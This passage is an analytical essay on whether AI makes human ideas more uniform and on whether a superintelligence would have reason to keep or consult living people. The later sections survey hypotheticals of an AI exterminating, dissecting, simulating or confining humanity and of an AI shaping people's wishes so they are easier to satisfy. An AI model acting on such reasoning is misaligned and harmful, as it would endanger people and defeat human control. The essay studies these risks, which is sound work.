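Later studies find clearer convergence in how people express themselves than in what they think. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, in which language models made writing simpler and more uniform but left its core content the same. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, with more contestants starting their random number generators with 42, for example. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged.

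When people ask a model for ideas, their ideas can become more alike too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment where ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were less varied because ChatGPT had made similar suggestions to different people. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study of 67.9 million papers that found researchers who used AI benefited individually while research as a whole narrowed. That study covers 1980 to 2024 and includes older kinds of machine learning, so chatbots cannot explain all of the narrowing. Scientists may also have moved toward questions with plenty of data for AI to analyse.

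Some of the largest reported effects come from comparing human writing with text that models wrote alone. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), for example, Moon and colleagues found that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. Most studies make this kind of comparison, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* points out. It shows how similar models' writing is, not how similar people become when they use models. Common measures of similarity also respond to text length, as *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) notes.

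There is little evidence on whether these effects last once people stop using AI. In a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who had written essays with a language model later did worse when writing without it than people who had never used one. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider this weak evidence, because the study was small and short and neuroscientists disagree about what its brain recordings mean. Even if the result holds up, a drop in individual performance would not show whether a group's ideas stay alike or become varied again.

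### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players learned from AI and became more inventive, at least for a time. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made significantly better decisions. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better play.

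A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. In another study it cites, the quality of players' moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players improved the most.

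But new moves don't necessarily make Go players different from one another, because a move counts as new the first time someone plays it, even if everyone copies it from the same program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people have chosen the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

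In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 human games played since 1600. The variety of opening moves reached a low point in 2012 and rose only moderately after AlphaGo. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Players seem to have absorbed a batch of new ideas without becoming permanently more inventive.

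Several differences might explain why AI encouraged new moves in Go but made stories more alike. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, so it could suggest moves outside human tradition, whereas GPT-4 learned about plots from human stories. Go players also get clear feedback, because a program can estimate how each move changes their chance of winning. They have a reason to surprise their opponents, and they must choose tournament moves without the program's help. Doshi and Hauser's writers had no opponent and no prize for originality. Kaggle's contests, like Go, reward people for beating one another, which may help explain why contestants' approaches stayed varied. Doshi and Hauser suggest an experiment that pays writers for novelty, which would test part of this explanation.

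### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Researchers have used two theoretical models to study what would happen if most people relied on AI for a long time. In Peterson (2024), *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, 25 simulated people contribute to shared knowledge of a subject. Each can do full research, which might turn up anything, or pay less for an AI answer, which leaves out whatever is far from the average. The Decoder gives Peterson's example of a chatbot that answers "monetary policy" when someone asks what causes inflation. This answer omits other explanations, even though it isn't made up.

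People in the simulation choose between options based on their price and how much each has recently improved the shared picture. AI can therefore be a reasonable choice for each person. But the shared picture consists of the latest 100 findings, so its tails thin out if too many of them come from AI.

Peterson measures how far the picture is from the truth on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 when AI cost the same as research, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price.

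These figures assume that the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of what there is to find. When it leaves out only what is more than two standard deviations away, the effect is minimal. Peterson also assumes that each new generation mistakes the current picture for the full range of possible knowledge. Without that assumption, the tails still thin out, but the loss does not keep getting worse. The loss is also smaller when people quickly notice that neglected subjects have become more rewarding to study.

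### Acemoglu's model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how AI can reduce the effort people put into learning. A doctor who puzzles over an unusual patient learns about that patient and a little about medicine in general, which other doctors can use. If an AI system diagnoses the patient, the doctor can skip the effort, but the general lesson is lost. Each doctor has reason to skip it, because helping colleagues brings no reward. But general knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change, and under the model's assumptions, advice about a particular patient is useless without general knowledge.

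General knowledge can shrink to zero only if the elasticity of effort, ε, is above 4. This elasticity measures how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. At 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

The figure of 4 comes from comparing two quantities when general knowledge, *X*, is already scarce:

effort people make ∝ *X*^(ε/2)

effort needed to maintain knowledge ∝ *X*²

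If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With ε = 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With ε = 2, it falls only by half, so knowledge can recover.

When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough knowledge can avoid the trap, unless AI advice is so accurate that collapse is inevitable. When it is below 4, there is no trap, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, people eventually end up worse off as AI advice improves.

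### Objections to Acemoglu's model

Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity that the trap depends on. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between professions. Doctors and engineers, for example, have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and learns only for immediate private benefit. Real societies include older experts who teach and maintain standards for other people's sake. In the model, any steady supply of general knowledge that doesn't depend on private benefit removes the zero-knowledge trap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for knowledge that AI produces. But more accurate advice still lowers general knowledge in that version, so a society could avoid the trap and still know much less than before.

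The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi reply that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already adds to it. The mathematical proofs of October and November 2026 are even clearer examples. AI can also help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that people may now be doing the same reasoning in private chats.

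They also note that similar warnings have proved wrong before, such as Socrates' worry in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. But they acknowledge that writing stores the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself, so those earlier cases may be a poor guide to AI's effects.

### Ways to preserve independence

Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after a temporary ban that lets general knowledge recover. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that this could work, because no company wants to weaken its own product. They prefer the model's other remedy, finding better ways to pool what people learn. How this is done matters, though. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in a related model that AI systems trained on local or specialised information improve learning, and that replacing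 them with one global system makes it worse in at least one respect.

A simpler precaution is to have people form a view before they see the model's. The safety study described earlier offers some support for this, since people caught fewer of Claude Sonnet's mistakes once they had seen its suggestions. But the study doesn't show whether people who have written down a correct answer will keep it once they see the model's, or whether the same precaution would keep stories and inventions varied.

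Giving people different AI systems may not help much. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people's writing converges in style even when they use models from different companies. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes varying AI systems' personas, which would at least avoid the problem in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where everyone's ideas came from the same few prompts.

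How people use AI matters too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* notes that students who already enjoyed writing tend to add their own thinking to what a model produces, while those who struggled are more likely to adopt its text unchanged. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy an AI system that was learning from them. Easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit unless people went back to learning for themselves whenever a copied answer failed. That is easier in Go than in a field like education, where people may take years to discover that a method is bad.

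Some people could also avoid AI altogether, but they might fall behind, as the Korean army's Go players did, and their independence would then be worth less.

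## Would a superintelligence have reason to consult living people?

People who stay independent of AI may fall so far behind that their independence is worth little, and everyone would be far behind a superintelligence. Some writers still think that such a system would have reason to keep people and learn from them. Their arguments rely on one or more of these premises:

1. People are too complex to simulate without losing information, so a system that wants to understand them has to keep them.
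2. A curious system would find people more interesting than anything it could replace them with.
3. Independent minds reveal errors that a system cannot find in itself.
4. People can in principle understand anything that any mind can, so no AI could differ from them in kind.

These premises concern only what people could add to a superintelligence's knowledge, and nobody's moral worth depends on whether they are true.

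### Is humanity too complex to simulate?

In *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan assumes that a superintelligence would want to know as much as possible and argues that it would therefore avoid destroying humanity. He compares its model of people to a map. Every map leaves something out, and the only complete map of a city would be the city itself. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest program that reproduced every moment of someone's life might be as long as a full record of that life.

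Dekan adds that human society may be computationally irreducible, which means nobody can work out what it will do without running through every step. He also cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about colliding billiard balls to show that tiny causes can have large effects. Predicting the ninth collision would require accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

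If an AI managed to simulate people accurately, it would face what Iain M. Banks called the simming problem in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. In the novel, some questions about a society can be answered only by simulating its members in great detail. Simulated people who reacted that realistically would also hope and suffer, so switching off the simulation would amount to genocide.

The simming problem protects people only if the system objects to killing simulated people. Such a system would presumably object to killing real people too, whether or not it could learn anything from them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), expects that a purely curious AI would not care whether its simulated people were conscious. It might also choose simulations that need little computing power, like the game SimCity, whose citizens have little more than preferences about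 traffic.

Dekan accepts that a rough model would be good enough for routine purposes, but argues that rare events often matter most and that a small invention or cultural shift could ruin the model's forecasts. That is a fair point about forecasting. For example, a model of the world economy built in 2016 might have been right about trade and wages but missed the invention of the transformer in 2017.

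But a simulation doesn't have to follow real history to be informative. Meteorologists can say how often it rains in Leeds in July, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Similarly, an AI could still learn how societies tend to behave from a simulated society that diverged from the real one within a week. If its inhabitants invented a better battery, it would work just as well as one invented by real people. Chaos prevents the AI from knowing what the actual people will do, but that matters only if the AI cares about those people or has to deal with them.

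Something can also be hard to predict without being worth studying. One commenter on Dekan's essay points out that the only way to learn more digits of π is to keep computing them. By Dekan's reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible should turn people's atoms into computers to calculate more digits. Dekan replies that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things, and people are more complex than π.

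Kolmogorov complexity supports Dekan on π, since a short program can print its digits. But random noise is more complex than people by the same measure, and Alexander warns that an AI that valued this kind of complexity might replace people with noise. Epiplexity would suit his argument better because it counts only structure that an observer can learn. The digits of π and random noise have very little of it, while human history presumably has a great deal.

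Another commenter accepts that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but thinks it would stop needing them once the simulations were accurate. Dekan doubts that an AI could ever calibrate them well enough, and expects it would want to observe real people instead. The commenter answers that, even if simulation is possible, the AI would need real people to check the simulations against. People change, so a model of them goes out of date. However, an AI needs an up-to-date model of living people only while there are living people. If it wanted to know only about people as they were in 2026, a good enough record would be sufficient.

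### Would a curious AI find people interesting?

Elon Musk based his safety plan on curiosity when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. He said that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that people are probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

Alexander answers that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare the two halves. It might also lose interest, just as scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. Alexander expects that the AI would scan everyone, discard the originals, and run simulations until it had learned the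 general principles of intelligent life.

He also objects to the comparison with rocks. A superintelligence could make new things to study, such as a race of intelligent lizards, and after a thousand years of studying people it would probably find the lizards more interesting. A commenter on Dekan's essay argues more generally that anything that already exists is unlikely to be the best possible thing for a given purpose, because nobody optimised it for that purpose. So an AI looking for interesting things can do better by designing them.

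The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Musk in February 2026, saying that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that a curious system would want many kinds of intelligence as well as a large amount. He said that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and that the AI would never find out how humanity might have developed. Patel replied that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot.

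Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He adds that, for a system that tries to maximize something, people would have to compare well with everything else it could do, not just be more interesting than a few dull alternatives. He also notes that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

Musk is right that a superintelligence could eventually leave people alone while giving up very little. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that had spread through the solar system could spare all of it. But before the system had left Earth, the planet's energy and materials would be nearly everything it had. Leaving people alone would therefore mean giving up the largest share of its resources at the beginning, when it might also have the most to learn from them.

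Musk's later statements make curiosity look like weaker protection. In *马斯克最新访谈*, an edited transcript published by the Chinese news site TMTPost in October 2026, he repeats that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops. But he also says that a vastly more intelligent AI would probably not care about people, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees alone in the jungle. In December, according to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng, he suggested that aliens might avoid Earth because they find us too primitive, like travellers who glance at an island of chimpanzees and sail on. If advanced aliens wouldn't be curious enough to stop, it is hard to see why a superintelligence would be curious about us.

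Any argument from curiosity also depends on why the system values truth. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on an online forum, points out that people mostly value truth because it helps them make useful predictions, although a child who loves dinosaurs learns about them for other reasons. A system that valued knowledge only for its uses would need to understand people only while they affected its plans, and their unpredictability might be a reason to get rid of them.

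Dekan replies that a system could not become superintelligent without valuing learning about increasingly complex things. AlphaZero is a counterexample on a small scale. It became superhuman at Go by training to win, and nothing in its design made it value knowledge of the game for its own sake. Developers also can't be sure of giving a system the kind of curiosity they intended. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring jungles and distant moons, but whose real aim is to know where every atom in the solar system is, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system.

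### Could people find a superintelligence's mistakes?

Independent human judgement would be useful even to a system that wasn't curious about people, because it can reveal mistaken beliefs, which can ruin almost any plan. The blogger damianreloaded101 argues in *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* that every model of the world leaves something out and that people can show a superintelligence where its own model fails. When people do something it did not expect, it learns that one of its assumptions was wrong. Synthetic data from its own models would not surprise it in this way.

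People don't have to be accurate to be useful in this way, as they do when their estimates are pooled. A man who refuses free medical treatment because of a superstition can show that the AI's model of patients is wrong, even though he is wrong about medicine. The benefit is limited because most such surprises would be about people, and they couldn't expose a mistake about how stars form. The weather, ant colonies and other AI systems could also surprise a superintelligence. damianreloaded101 concedes that people would lose this role if a superintelligence could simulate them accurately and with little computation.

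In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from varied advice, but say it could design AI minds that differ from one another more than people do and use much less energy. Experiments on today's models show that superficial differences, such as invented personalities, are not enough, but they can't settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

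Defenders can answer that a designer's blind spots may affect every mind it designs. A system that had never thought of germs would not build an adviser to look for them. It did not design people, so their blind spots should differ from its own. Even so, the system could get unplanned advisers by choosing designs at random or by letting simple programs evolve in a simulated world. Most would be useless, but a superintelligence might be able to test billions of them.

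Musk now makes a related argument, reported by ifeng, that civilisation should keep people as a backup because they have already proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. A software fault that disabled every machine would not harm people, and the machines would keep running if a virus killed people. Keeping people would therefore be sensible for a system with the goal of preserving intelligence. But people could serve as a backup only if they could still grow food and run power stations without AI, and the system would have to compare them with other backups, such as older machines stored on the Moon.

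### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can, in principle, understand whatever there is to understand. He thinks any mind that can invent and criticise explanations has this ability, much as an ordinary laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. On this view, an AI that could invent and criticise explanations would be another person, perhaps with a faster mind and a better memory, and people could use computers to make up the difference in speed and memory.

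Deutsch also follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that nobody can predict what people will discover, because anyone who could predict a new idea in full would already have it. If that is right, a superintelligence could not know in advance that a particular person had nothing to teach it.

There is a mathematical theory of universal computers, but nobody has proved an equivalent result about minds. Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't account for how long thinking takes. Suppose a superintelligence thinks a million times faster than a person. In the five minutes a person took to answer a question, it could do about nine and a half years' worth of human thinking. It could work on other things while it waited, but it would often find the answer itself before the person had finished speaking.

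Universality also applies to machines. If any universal explainer can have any idea, another AI could have the ideas a person would have had, and nobody could predict that AI's ideas either. Deutsch's view is a good reason to think people could always contribute something, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would do better to ask a person than another machine.

### What is one more human contribution worth?

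Decision theory has a standard way to measure what advice is worth. The value of information is how much better someone expects to do by hearing the advice before deciding. A superintelligence with limited resources would have reason to consult a person if

gain from the contribution − cost of getting it > the same difference for the best alternative use of the resources

Suppose the system must choose between two designs for a telescope. The right choice earns 100 points and the wrong one earns none. The system is 90% sure that design A is right, so without advice it chooses A and expects 90 points. It could ask an astronomer who is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of its own. If she chose B, the system's confidence in A would fall only to 79%. It would therefore choose A whatever she said, so asking her would not raise its expected score.

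If it asked three such astronomers and they all chose B, its confidence in A would fall to about 41% and it would switch to B. This would happen about 6% of the time, and being able to switch raises the expected result from 90 points to 91. If the system started 99% sure of A, it would switch only if at least six astronomers were asked and all six chose B, and asking six would raise the expected result by less than 0.05 points.

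The system also has to consider the alternatives. Suppose an experiment would identify the right design 95% of the time, also independently. It would raise the expected result to 95 points, a gain of 5. If running the experiment took 2 points off the result and consulting the astronomers took off half a point, the net gain would be 3 points from the experiment and 0.5 from the astronomers. The experiment would then be the better choice for a system that could use only one of them.

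Yudkowsky and Soares apply a strict version of this test. They argue that an AI would keep people only if people were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and that people are almost never the best way to satisfy a preference. They also suspect that people who disagree start from the pleasant conclusion that an AI would keep us and then look for reasons. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they apply the test to Musk's plan and conclude that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

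Living people may be worth consulting even if they aren't the best source of knowledge, because the gains from any one source usually diminish as more resources go into it. If the gains stayed constant, the system should put everything into the best source. For example, a library that already has a million physics books would gain more from its first book on beekeeping than from another on physics. A superintelligence that had already built a million varieties of machine might likewise learn more from one living civilisation with a different origin than from the next variety. This is the best version of Musk's argument, but it depends on how quickly the gains from designing new minds would diminish, which nobody knows.

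A superintelligence would also have reason to keep people alive if it were unsure whether it would need them later, because extinction is permanent. This reason would be weaker if it had detailed scans or frozen embryos from which it could bring people back.

Economists might add that people can be worth employing even if AI is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from having one, because the time she saves is worth more in the operating theatre. But she can't use the resources that support her secretary to create another surgeon, whereas a superintelligence might be able to use the land and energy that support people to run more copies of itself.

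### A sample, some people or everyone?

Even if a superintelligence needs information from people, it may not need to keep consulting them. A sample collected once would be enough to learn how the human body works or which mistakes people tend to make. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. Dekan's argument about complexity rules this out only if the AI needs to know what particular people will do next.

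A superintelligence would need some living people to keep checking its model of people, though perhaps only tens of thousands, the number needed to notice most rare reactions to a drug. Those people would not have to be free. One commenter on Dekan's essay imagines an AI studying real people on thousands of planets, where they live under a false sky as in the film *The Truman Show*.

In Henrich's model, doubling a population of billions adds no more to the growth of skill than doubling a population of 500. So although a need for new ideas might justify a larger population, the additional billions of people would be hard to justify by their ideas alone.

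People's freedom might still be useful to the system. People who follow an AI's instructions show it mostly what obedient people do, and people who copy its ideas are less likely to notice its mistakes. If it wanted independent judgements or inventions, it would have to let people disagree with it and pursue projects it considered pointless. It might also have to hide some of its own conclusions. But even if a superintelligence needed some people to be free, this wouldn't give it a reason to make them healthy or happy. A village cut off from medicine and trade could be very independent and also miserable, and a researcher studying how people cope with hunger might even prefer to leave it that way.

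### A system whose aim is to serve people

A superintelligence that aims to serve people has a particular reason to consult them, because their wishes help determine whether it has succeeded. Suppose it is deciding whether to build a tram line through a town. It thinks there is an even chance that residents would welcome the line, worth +10, or dislike it, worth −6. If it builds without asking, the expected value is +2. If it asks first and builds only if they want the line, the expected value is +5, so their answer is worth 3. The system could not work out their answer just by understanding engineering better.

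If it could predict with 99% confidence that they would welcome the line, asking would be worth only 0.06 points. A superintelligence might know most people's wishes about most things this well, so it would have little reason to ask whether someone wanted a headache to stop. It would have more to learn about choices people had never faced. Someone deciding whether to live for 500 years might not have a settled preference until they had thought about it, talked to friends and perhaps lived the first 150 years. As Reed argues about products, some facts about what people want don't exist until they choose.

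Such a system couldn't replace the residents with more varied or efficient advisers. A designed mind might predict their answer, but if it wanted the tram line and the residents didn't, building the line would still be a failure. The designed mind's opinion would count only if the system also aimed to serve that mind.

Of the aims considered here, only serving people therefore makes present human wishes important in themselves, but a system could pursue this aim badly. It could encourage people to want simple things that are easier to provide, so that it rarely needed to ask what they wanted. To prevent this, its designers would have to tell it to serve the wishes people form without its pressure, but those wishes would be hard to measure in a society where everyone talks to it daily. Alexander would rather have developers begin with AI that follows orders, partly because people could tell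 it to stop if its idea of a good goal turned out to be harmful. Such a system would depend on living people for every new instruction, however well it could predict what they would say.
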